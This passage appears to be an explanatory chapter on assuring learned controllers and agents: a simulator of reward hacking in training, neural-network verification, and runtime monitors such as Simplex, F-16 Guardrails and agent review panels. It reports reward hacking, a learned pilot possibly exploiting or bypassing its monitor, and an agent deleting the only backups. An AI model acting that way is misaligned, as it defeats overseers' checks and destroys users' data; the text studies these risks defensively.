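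$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ holds the probabilities at step $t$, and $B_t$ holds the outcomes of that step's attempts. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both allow a hack on one task to make hacks on others more likely. The symbol ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries.

The simulator was fitted to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It then predicted the results of eight training plans for a model with 4 billion parameters, with a typical error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each plan had an error of 23.5%, because the timing varies so much between runs. A model's hacking rate before training was not enough to predict when hacking would take over.

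The simulator also helped Deng and colleagues find orderings of the same tasks that let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking took over. Ordering the tasks from easy to hard made hacking worse. Wong and colleagues made the whole set of tasks easier and did not test the order, so their result does not contradict this one. Both studies used programming problems with known flaws and could identify the hacks. The simulator would have no hacking data to learn from if nobody had found the flaw.

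## Verifying the trained controller

Tests and tripwires only sample what a system does, so they can miss a rare fault. Verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody thought to try. For a network as small as the cruise controller's, a computer can find such a proof in seconds.

### What a verifier tries to prove

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the problem as proving that

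$$F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in B$$

Here $B$ is a *box*, which gives each input a range. $F$ can combine the network with anything computed from its output. Suppose an engineer wants the cruise controller to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared whenever the gap is below 30 metres and the car is closing on the one in front. If $N(x)$ is the acceleration the network commands, the engineer sets $F(x) = -2 - N(x)$ and chooses a box that covers those situations.

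Testing cannot prove that the trained controller always behaves correctly. A grid with 100 values for each of five inputs has 10 billion points, and even if the network passed at every one, it could still misbehave between them.

A verifier proves the property, finds a *counterexample* (an input that violates it), or runs out of time before doing either. A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property given enough time.

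### Bounds by hand

Most of the networks in this section use the function $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The output $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. The simplest way to try to prove this is *interval bound propagation*, which computes a range for each neuron and combines the ranges. Each neuron produces values between 0 and 1, so the method bounds $y$ between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that $y$ is at most 1, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, which no single $x$ can cause.

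Splitting the range at zero solves this problem. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, the first outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0. The output is at most 1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

*Linear relaxation* can do better without a split. If a neuron's input lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

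$$\alpha x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}$$

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1 because the terms in $x$ cancel. Intervals do not capture this cancellation because they record only how large each neuron's output can be, not how it depends on the input.

Harder functions need both techniques. The function

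$$z = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

rises from zero to a peak of 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to zero. The methods give these upper bounds:

| Method | Upper bound on $z$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 |
| Linear relaxation with α = 0 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slope, α = 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Linear relaxation after a split at 0 | 0.5 |

After the split, both neurons output zero in the left half. In the right half, the first neuron outputs $x$, and a slope of 1/2 for the second gives $z \le x - \tfrac{1}{2}(2x-1) = 0.5$. An engineer who needed to prove that $z$ stays below 0.6 would therefore need the split.

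### From Reluplex to alpha-beta-CROWN

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN automates this procedure. It starts at the output of $F$ and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a linear function of the inputs that lies below $F$ everywhere in the box:

$$F(x) \ge a^{\top}x + b$$

The right-hand side is smallest at a corner of the box, and this minimum is easy to calculate. If it is positive, the property holds. The whole pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic operation in training a network.

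The tool first searches for a counterexample, because finding one disproves the property. If it finds none, it tries a single pass over the whole box. If that is inconclusive, it uses *branch-and-bound*, which splits the box, discards the parts where the bound is now positive and splits the rest again. Li and colleagues usually split the input with the largest value of $|a_i|(u_i - l_i)$, the one that moves the linear bound most across the box. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

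Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs three times gives 32,768 boxes. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give $2^{3072}$ boxes. For networks with that many inputs, the tool can instead split on whether a particular neuron is active, which makes that neuron exactly linear in each case.

An earlier tool, Reluplex, showed in 2017 that exact proofs were possible for networks of practical interest. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It considered a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when it had to, since 300 neurons can have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of these cases.

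Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Their competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Even so, no known algorithm is fast on every network, because the general problem is NP-complete. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates this by turning logic puzzles with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, so that checking the network means solving the puzzle.

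### Reachable sets

To prove that the car itself is safe, the engineer also needs a model of the physics. If $f$ is that model and π is the network, the closed loop moves from one state to the next by

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) = g(x_t)$$

A verifier can bound $g$ in the same way it bounds a network. From a box of starting states, it computes a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the closed loop is safe for that many steps. Any error in the sets must make them too large, since a set that is too small could miss an unsafe state.

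Small errors can grow quickly over many steps. For example, a controller might halve the state at each step, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5x_t$, starting from a state between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 after one step, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true range extends to about 0.001.

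Linear bounds avoid the error in this example because they preserve the dependence on the shared $x$. For nonlinear dynamics, tools use richer descriptions such as *zonotopes*, which are many-sided shapes that can record how variables depend on each other, and *Taylor models*, which are polynomials with an interval for their error.

### The cruise-control benchmark

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition for closed-loop verifiers. One of its problems is the small car-following network from the first section. The proof has to cover every combination of these starting conditions:

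| Quantity | Starting range |
|---|---|
| Gap between the cars | 79 to 100 metres |
| Speed of the car in front | 32 to 32.2 metres per second |
| Speed of the controlled car | 30 to 30.2 metres per second |
| Acceleration of both cars | 0 |

The car in front then receives a command to brake at 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, in which the network makes 50 decisions, the gap in metres must stay above 10 + 1.4 × the controlled car's speed. The physical model includes air drag and a short lag before each car responds to a command.

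CORA proved the property for these conditions in 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and JuliaReach in 0.5. A fourth tool, immrax, took 0.1 seconds on a version in which the network adjusts its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds.

The property is weak enough that the controlled car could satisfy it while ignoring the car in front and holding its speed at 30.2 metres per second. In the worst case, the gap after five seconds would be about 67 metres, well above the required 52, and the car would not break the rule until about 6.6 seconds in. The proof therefore mostly rules out a network that speeds up when it should not. Evidence of good braking would require a longer horizon or a harder stop by the car in front.

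The starting ranges are also narrow. Covering every pair of speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second in steps of 0.2 would take 40,000 boxes like this one. At three seconds each, that is about 33 hours of computing, which is feasible. Many boxes would fail because no controller could avoid breaking the rule in those cases, but the failures would help the engineer set the car's operating limits.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

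Computing reachable sets for longer becomes harder as the errors build up. Control engineers have an older way to prove that a system behaves well indefinitely. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ assigns each state a number that acts like energy, which a swinging pendulum with friction keeps losing until it comes to rest. If $x^*$ is the state in which the system should settle, the conditions for a system that moves in steps are

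$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ elsewhere}, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, the energy falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

These conditions need to hold only in a region that the system never leaves. Li and colleagues define it as the states in a box $B$ where $V(x)$ is below some level ρ. The verifier then checks that every $x$ in $B$ satisfies

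$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad \text{or} \quad \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \in B\big)$$

A state inside the region therefore leads to another state inside it with less energy. The proof covers any number of steps, even though the verifier checks only one.

The method can also allow for disturbances such as wind. If a disturbance adds at most $d$ to the energy at each step, the system stays in the region as long as $d \le \kappa\rho$, because at the edge the controller removes at least as much energy as the disturbance adds.

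A *barrier function* $h$ proves only that a system stays safe, without requiring it to settle. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. For a system that changes continuously, with $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x))$, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \ge -\alpha\, h(x) \quad \text{wherever } h(x) \ge 0$$

for some positive number α. The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall, but at the boundary, where $h = 0$, it may not.

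An obvious choice for the cruise controller is the gap minus the required gap, $h = D - 10 - 1.4v$. If the car in front travels at $v_f$ and the controlled car has acceleration $a$, then $h$ changes at the rate $v_f - v - 1.4a$, ignoring the lag. At the boundary, the car must therefore brake at a rate of at least

$$\frac{v - v_f}{1.4}$$

The traffic-smoothing controller can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, so it can meet this condition only if the car is closing at 4.2 metres per second or less. A car that reaches the boundary faster than that will break the rule whatever the network does. The engineer needs a barrier function that also depends on closing speed, so that it excludes states from which a violation is unavoidable.

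Finding a suitable function is often the hard part. Researchers can train a second network to serve as $V$ or $h$, then check it with the verifier. Engineers also use barrier functions during operation to correct a controller's commands.

### What the closed-loop tools could prove in 2026

The four tools in ARCH-COMP 2026 attempted up to 12 benchmarks. The table shows how many seconds three of them needed for some of the benchmarks.

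| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Navigation, normal training | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | Undecided |
| Airplane | Shown unsafe (6.8) | Shown unsafe (6.1) | Shown unsafe (1.9) |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result reported | Undecided |

In the navigation problem, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and complete the task. One was trained normally, on individual states, and the other was trained to be robust, on whole sets of nearby states. CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the normally trained controller as the robust one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 640 boxes for the normally trained controller, compared with 25 for the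 robust one.

The airplane controller must keep a simulated aircraft's sideways position and its angles within limits for two seconds. JuliaReach started with every variable at its highest allowed value and found a violation within seven control steps. Finding a violation is more useful to an engineer than a failed proof because it identifies a specific flight to examine.

Spacecraft docking remained undecided. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set grew too large for a proof either way. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting conditions probably add to the difficulty. At the closest starting point and highest starting speed, the spacecraft is already within 0.01 metres per second of the limit, so even a small overestimate prevents a proof. JuliaReach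 succeeded with half the range of starting velocities.

The set of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several of them. None of the controllers had more than 1,000 neurons.

### Competitions for networks alone

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on much larger networks that are not in a closed loop. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with alpha-beta-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026 the number of tools grew to 13. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property to verify and a time limit.

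| Tool (2026) | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That rate may not hold for an engineer's problems, because researchers proposed the benchmarks with current tools in mind and the teams voted on which to include. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting. It solved 46%, so branch-and-bound and other refinements account for much of the winner's lead.

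Vibecheck is a sign of how quickly this field could now move. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it finished within 2% of the winner on problems solved.

The last column matters most for safety, because an engineer who relies on a false proof is worse off than one who has no proof. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. It also includes networks with known answers, some of which have counterexamples that are hard to find with standard searches.

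Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. That program could be much simpler than the verifier, and engineers could prove it correct with the methods that Kaashoek and Zeldovich applied to their kernel. The checker would then reject any false proof caused by a bug in the verifier, so the bug could only waste time.

### What a proof leaves out

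A proof about a closed loop covers only a model of that loop, and the NNV cruise controller failed when the model of the car changed. The model also includes the controller's timing. In ARCH-COMP, CORA proved that a network could control a pendulum when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found that the same network failed with continuous updates.

Verification results also depend on assumptions about people. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a collision-avoidance system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond with different accelerations. For one starting rate of descent, CORA proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always uses a medium acceleration, but found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration.

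The cruise-control benchmark also assumes perfect sensors. To allow for ordinary errors, an engineer can give the network a reading $x + e$ instead of $x$ and prove the property for every $e$ within the radar's stated accuracy. This enlarges the set of inputs, which makes the proof harder, and the proof still would not cover a broken radar.

Finally, the specification covers only the hazards written into it. The benchmark requires the car to keep its distance, so a car that brakes to a halt on an empty road satisfies it. Preventing the car from moving too slowly for the traffic behind it would require a separate property and a model of the car behind.

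### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. But computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 as 0, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. If it subtracts first, it gets 4. A real network adds many numbers, in an order that can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

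In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier that is sound for the exact network can still be wrong about the network that runs. They built networks whose behaviour depended on the computing environment, including one that classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision and almost none at another. They tested eight verifiers, including a component of alpha-beta-CROWN, and all of them missed some of the planted behaviour.

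Those networks were malicious by design. In an ordinary cruise controller, rounding errors are likely to be tiny compared with a safety margin of several metres, and an engineer can require $F(x)$ to exceed a small positive number instead of zero. This small margin is a guarantee only if someone has also proved a limit on the rounding error. The finding is more worrying when an untrusted supplier provides the network, because a proof about the exact network might not reveal a hidden behaviour.

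Szász and colleagues suggest that sound verification will need strong assumptions about the environment in which the network runs. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding are fixed and known, a verifier can follow them exactly, so its bounds will hold for the real output. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and can limit the rounding error. Both approaches are realistic for a small controller on a dedicated chip, but much harder to arrange for a model that runs across many graphics processors.

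PyRAT's developers say that their tool handles floating-point arithmetic soundly on ordinary processors. Szász and colleagues' argument implies that this is enough only if the tool's calculations also cover every order of operations that the deployed system may use. A verified proof checker has the same limitation. It removes bugs in the verifier, but the theorem it checks guarantees nothing about the deployed network unless the theorem describes rounded arithmetic.

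VNN-COMP faces a version of this problem when a counterexample lies so close to the boundary that rounding decides whether it counts. The 2026 rules still award points to the tool that reported it, but they do not treat a competing tool's proof as refuted.

### Repairing a network and training it for proof

A counterexample shows where the controller fails, and the simplest repair is to add it to the training data. In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, a program repeatedly retrains the controller this way and checks it again until it finds no more violations. Li and colleagues note that this method typically needs a carefully chosen starting network and that the final network may still be hard to verify.

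*Certified training* uses the verifier's bounds directly. The engineer divides the inputs into boxes, and the verifier computes a lower bound $\underline{g}_i$ on the property in each one. Training then reduces the average shortfall:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0, -\underline{g}_i)$$

This works because the bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects them. If the bound for a box is hard to improve, the program splits the box. Once every bound is positive, training has in effect produced the proof. For a simulated quadrotor, a controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

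Training a network so that its behavior can be proved may reduce its performance. One image classifier in VNN-COMP 2026, trained to resist small changes to its input, labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, alpha-beta-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 in 255 to each pixel value would alter the correct label. For another 6.6%, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds. A network of the same type, trained to resist changes four times as large, labelled only 57.2% of the images correctly. The navigation results suggest that small controllers may lose less performance, since both versions did their job.

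Any repair changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies. This is a minor problem for the cruise controller, because proving the benchmark property again takes a few seconds.

### The distance to language models

Networks that verifiers can handle range widely in size, and the largest ones give too favourable an impression.

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Cruise-control benchmark | About 1,800 |
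| ACAS Xu | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP | 68,000–76,000 |
| Largest image classifier in VNN-COMP | 138 million |
| A small language model | 8 billion |

The properties for the 138-million-parameter classifier start with changes to a single pixel, which affect the network far less than changes to the whole image. The transformers are a better comparison for language models, which use the same basic design. But the developers of these transformers made them unusually small, with two or three layers, and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. A small language model has about 100,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

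Transformers are hard to verify partly because they multiply uncertain quantities together. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear bounds allow their product to be anything from −1 to 1 when both are zero. For a ReLU with the same input range, the bounding lines are at most 0.5 apart at zero, so products can make the bounds much looser. Researchers have begun to work on this problem, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), a proposal aimed at verifying large GPT models.

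Faster tools would not remove the other obstacles. A box of inputs can be defined for a gap or a speed, but nobody knows how to define one that contains every request to repair a program. In one VNN-COMP benchmark for text, a language model converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network with 4,000 parameters classifies the lists, for example to recognise when users are asking whether they are talking to a machine. Verifiers can prove that the small network gives the same answer throughout a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

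The coding agent also has no equivalent of the car's equations of motion, because its closed loop includes a file system, other programs and sometimes people. No one has written a function $F$ that is positive exactly when the agent has repaired a fault honestly. For these reasons, engineers cannot yet prove that the agent will never hack its reward. They can still prove properties of the ordinary software around it, such as the sandbox, and of small networks that filter its inputs or outputs.

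## Monitors and backup controllers during operation

An engineer who can't prove that a learned controller always behaves well can instead limit when it is in control. A *runtime monitor* checks the system while it operates, and a *backup controller* takes over before the learned controller can cause harm. Aerospace engineers call this *run-time assurance*, and the standard practice ASTM F3269 describes how to use it to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. The idea also works with human pilots. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16 fighter jets, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that predict when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, roll its wings level and pull it up.

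### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the *Simplex architecture* (unrelated to the simplex method for linear constraints). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in control. Engineers first used the architecture in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade controllers while a system was running.

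A state is *recoverable* if the safe controller, starting from there, can avoid harm indefinitely. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the action would lead to another recoverable state. If it would, the monitor allows it; otherwise the safe controller acts instead, which also keeps the state recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in one.

This argument does not depend on how the high-performance controller chooses its actions, so only the monitor and the safe controller need proof. An engineer can retrain the high-performance controller without repeating the proof.

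Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, state three conditions for runtime assurance. The safe controller must work from every state in which it might take over. The monitor must never approve an action that leads out of the recoverable states. The learned controller must be able to reach the brakes and the engine only through the monitor. A rule that skips the monitor's check when the network outputs high confidence would break the last condition, because a faulty network can also output high confidence.

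Nesti and colleagues separate the neural network from the safety components on a single chip. The network runs under Linux in one isolated compartment, while the monitor, safe controller, sensors and actuators belong to another. If the network's output arrives late, the monitor can treat the delay as a fault and switch to the safe controller.

The failsafe code in the traffic-smoothing car is a small system of this kind. At 30 metres per second, it would start braking about 210 metres from a stationary obstacle, which leaves enough room to stop. But if the car in front brakes hard, the code may take over when it can no longer prevent a crash.

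### When the monitor has to brake

Suppose a car has a separate emergency brake that can slow it by 6 metres per second squared, and a stationary obstacle lies ahead. At speed $v$, with braking rate $a$ and a delay of τ seconds before the brakes act, the monitor must intervene when the distance to the obstacle falls to

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau$$

At 30 metres per second the car needs 75 metres to stop, and it covers another 3 metres during a delay of 0.1 seconds. If the car holds its speed during the delay, the monitor must act while at least 78 metres remain. If the network is commanding its maximum acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the required distance rises to 78.8 metres.

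On a wet road the same brakes may slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is then 150 metres, and a car that begins braking with 75 metres left hits the obstacle at about 21 metres per second. The monitor and the brakes both worked as specified, and the proof is correct, but it applies only to a dry road.

The engineer could set the threshold at 153 metres for all conditions. On dry roads the monitor would then intervene 75 metres earlier than necessary, often when the network was about to brake anyway. These false interventions also endanger the car behind. The engineer could instead reduce the speed limit in rain. At 21 metres per second, the car can stop within 78 metres even on the wet road.

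That requires the car to know that the road is wet. Wan and colleagues proved a limit on what any monitor can do when its sensors can't distinguish two situations reliably. At 152 metres, holding speed for another tenth of a second is safe on a dry road but leaves too little room on a wet one. For any monitor,

$$P(\text{allow} \mid \text{wet}) \;\ge\; P(\text{allow} \mid \text{dry}) - \delta$$

where δ measures how far the sensor readings differ between the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. A monitor that allows the car to continue 90% of the time on dry roads must allow it at least 90% of the time on wet ones if δ is 0, and at least 60% of the time if δ is 0.3. A cleverer algorithm can't get around this. The engineer can keep the car off wet roads, permit only actions that are safe on both, or add a sensor that measures grip.

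### Switching, shielding and blending

A monitor can intervene in several ways. *Switching* hands full control to the safe controller. *Shielding* leaves the learned controller in charge but blocks or changes individual actions. A *safety filter* of this type usually makes the smallest change that satisfies a barrier condition like those in the previous section. *Blending* mixes the two controllers' commands:

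$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. The weight λ is 1 at the boundary and approaches 0 far from it.

The table compares them for the car at 30 metres per second on a dry road, ignoring the delay. The network's command is to hold the car's speed. The distance that would be left after an emergency stop is $h$. The table uses two invented settings, a filter that lets $h$ shrink at a rate of at most $h$ metres per second and a β of 0.1.

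| Margin $h$ (metres) | Switching | Safety filter | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 15 | 0 | −3 | −1.3 |
| 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

(Commanded acceleration in metres per second squared.)

Switching leaves the network's commands unchanged for longest and then brakes abruptly. It can also make a system unstable if control passes rapidly back and forth, so engineers often require a larger margin for returning control to the network than for taking it away. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, but it needs a barrier function and, for complicated systems, an optimisation at every step. Blending takes little computation but slightly alters commands that were already safe.

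The methods can also be combined. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest shielding for single bad actions and switching when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold.

All of them need a way to compute the boundary. Engineers can use Lyapunov functions or reachable sets, although Nesti and colleagues warn that computing reachable sets may take more processing power than a small onboard processor has. If engineers can't describe the dangers with equations, they can use simple limits on speed and distance instead.

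### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested blending on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for flight-control experiments. Their system, Guardrails, had to keep the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and *load factor*, the acceleration the pilot feels, measured in multiples of gravity.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. From the aircraft's current state, a simplified model predicts what would happen if the turn began now. Let $\varphi_b(\theta, x)$ be the predicted state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre, $h$ the smallest margin to any limit, and $h_b$ a function that is zero or positive once the turn is complete. The margin that sets the blending weight is

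$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ h_b(\varphi_b(T,x)),\; \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(\varphi_b(\theta,x)) \right\}$$

If this is zero or positive, the aircraft can complete the turn within $T$ seconds without crossing a limit. The states where this holds form the recoverable set, which the computer does not have to map in full in advance.

The manoeuvre determines how early Guardrails must act. A level turn at a 60-degree bank has a load factor of 2, and at an assumed speed of 200 metres per second its radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary must start the turn at least that far away.

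The team ran fourteen test scenarios in five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to break the limits, for example by pulling hard on the stick, pushing towards an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and rolling towards a forbidden area. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits. The altitude and position limits held every time.

Guardrails kept the commanded load factor within its limits of 0.2 to 4 g, but the measured load factor overshot them by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the model. The wet road example is a more serious case of the same problem. The designers could have removed the overshoot with a margin or a better model, but they chose a simpler design.

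Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the weight λ fluctuated. A stronger backup would have damped this, but the Guardrails team similarly chose to leave the pilot with more control. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the programmed limits covered.

A human pilot flew every test, although the VISTA can also fly under AI control. In theory, the guarantee covers commands from almost any source as long as the model is accurate, but the flights checked the model only against the kinds of commands a person gives. A neural network can reverse its commands many times a second, and the actuators might respond in ways no test has revealed. A network trained with the filter in place might also learn to exploit the model's errors, just as a coding agent learns to exploit a flawed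 grader.

The human pilot could also override Guardrails, and did so to end one test. An AI pilot with the same option could bypass the monitor. The tests are strong evidence that the method works on a real jet, but weaker evidence that it would keep a learned pilot within its limits.

### When the monitor cannot see the danger

A monitor that relies on the learned system's own perception will approve a collision if that perception misses the obstacle. *Perception Simplex* therefore gives the monitor a separate, conventional detector that works on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

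$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This sets a safe speed. If the guarantee reaches 50 metres for the lowest obstacle that matters, the braking rule above allows about 24 metres per second on a dry road.

The detector can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may stop for one it would have passed. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these false interventions by giving the monitor the learned system's lane detection. For an obstacle in the next lane, the monitor then releases the throttle instead of making an emergency stop.

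Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unproven outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the function that produces the output and the function being monitored do not feed into each other. A monitor for the obstacle detector can therefore use lane detection, but not an earlier processing step that feeds the detector, because one fault in that step could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

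The researchers made the learned system miss obstacles in a simulator, with ten runs for each design:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in a nearby lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided every time | Finished 10 of 10 routes |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions | Finished 1 of 10 |
| Cooperative version | No collisions | Finished 7 of 10 |

In a separate test, the monitor alerted the planner to the obstacle it had missed and requested a new plan before resorting to the brakes. The car finished 29 of 39 routes.

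These results assume that obstacles stand still, sensors and brakes work, and lane detection is correct. These assumptions would not hold on a busy street. Lane and obstacle detection also came from the same network and sensors, so a shared fault could affect both. If both fail, the cooperative version may be less safe than Perception Simplex.

Monitors can also miss faults that their definition of safety doesn't cover. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that caused no immediate danger but made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of fuel. A standard Simplex monitor detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. Completion rose to 73% with a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, which it could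 do because someone had specified the mission's requirements.

### Software agents

For a car, a few numbers describe the danger, and braking nearly always reduces it. A coding agent has no comparable set of numbers and no comparable fallback action. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the possible failures of language-model agents at design time, and without such a list it is hard to say which states are safe. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting methods like Simplex to these agents an open question.

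*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space on a database system. It finds a folder called "active" among the backups, takes the name to mean backups still being written, and deletes the contents, which are the only usable restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. No measurable quantity like braking distance gives warning beforehand, and no action by a backup controller can undo the loss afterwards.

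Stopping is not always safe either, as with the half-converted database described earlier. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore tried to teach a guardrail both to recognise danger and to recover from it. They define a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative when the system has failed, and score each state by the best that any policy could do from there:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

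States with $V \ge 0$ are recoverable. A shopping task shows that some software does have a clear safe set. The agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 and could remove at most five items, so the cart is recoverable exactly when removing its five most expensive items would bring the total under $50.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small, 1-billion-parameter language model to estimate this score from text. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five before training. In a simulated driving task, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, close to the 85.2% of a guardrail with direct access to the simulator's state. A guardrail that simply stopped the agent had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended before the crash.

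The learned guardrail recognised only 56% of the actions from which its fallback would not recover. Both the monitor and the backup are now neural networks without proofs, so the method loses the main advantage of Simplex. It also needs a realistic simulator and a fixed definition of failure, which many software tasks lack.

He and Yu use a panel instead. The agent submits a proposed change with its evidence, and several language models from different families examine it in roles such as security auditor or database administrator. A separate gate carries out the change only if enough of them approve, and some roles have a veto. In their own tests of the system, using 500 invented scenarios, the share of unsafe changes approved fell from 18.5% with a single reviewer to 0.3% with the panel. The typical delay was 1.5 to 4 seconds.

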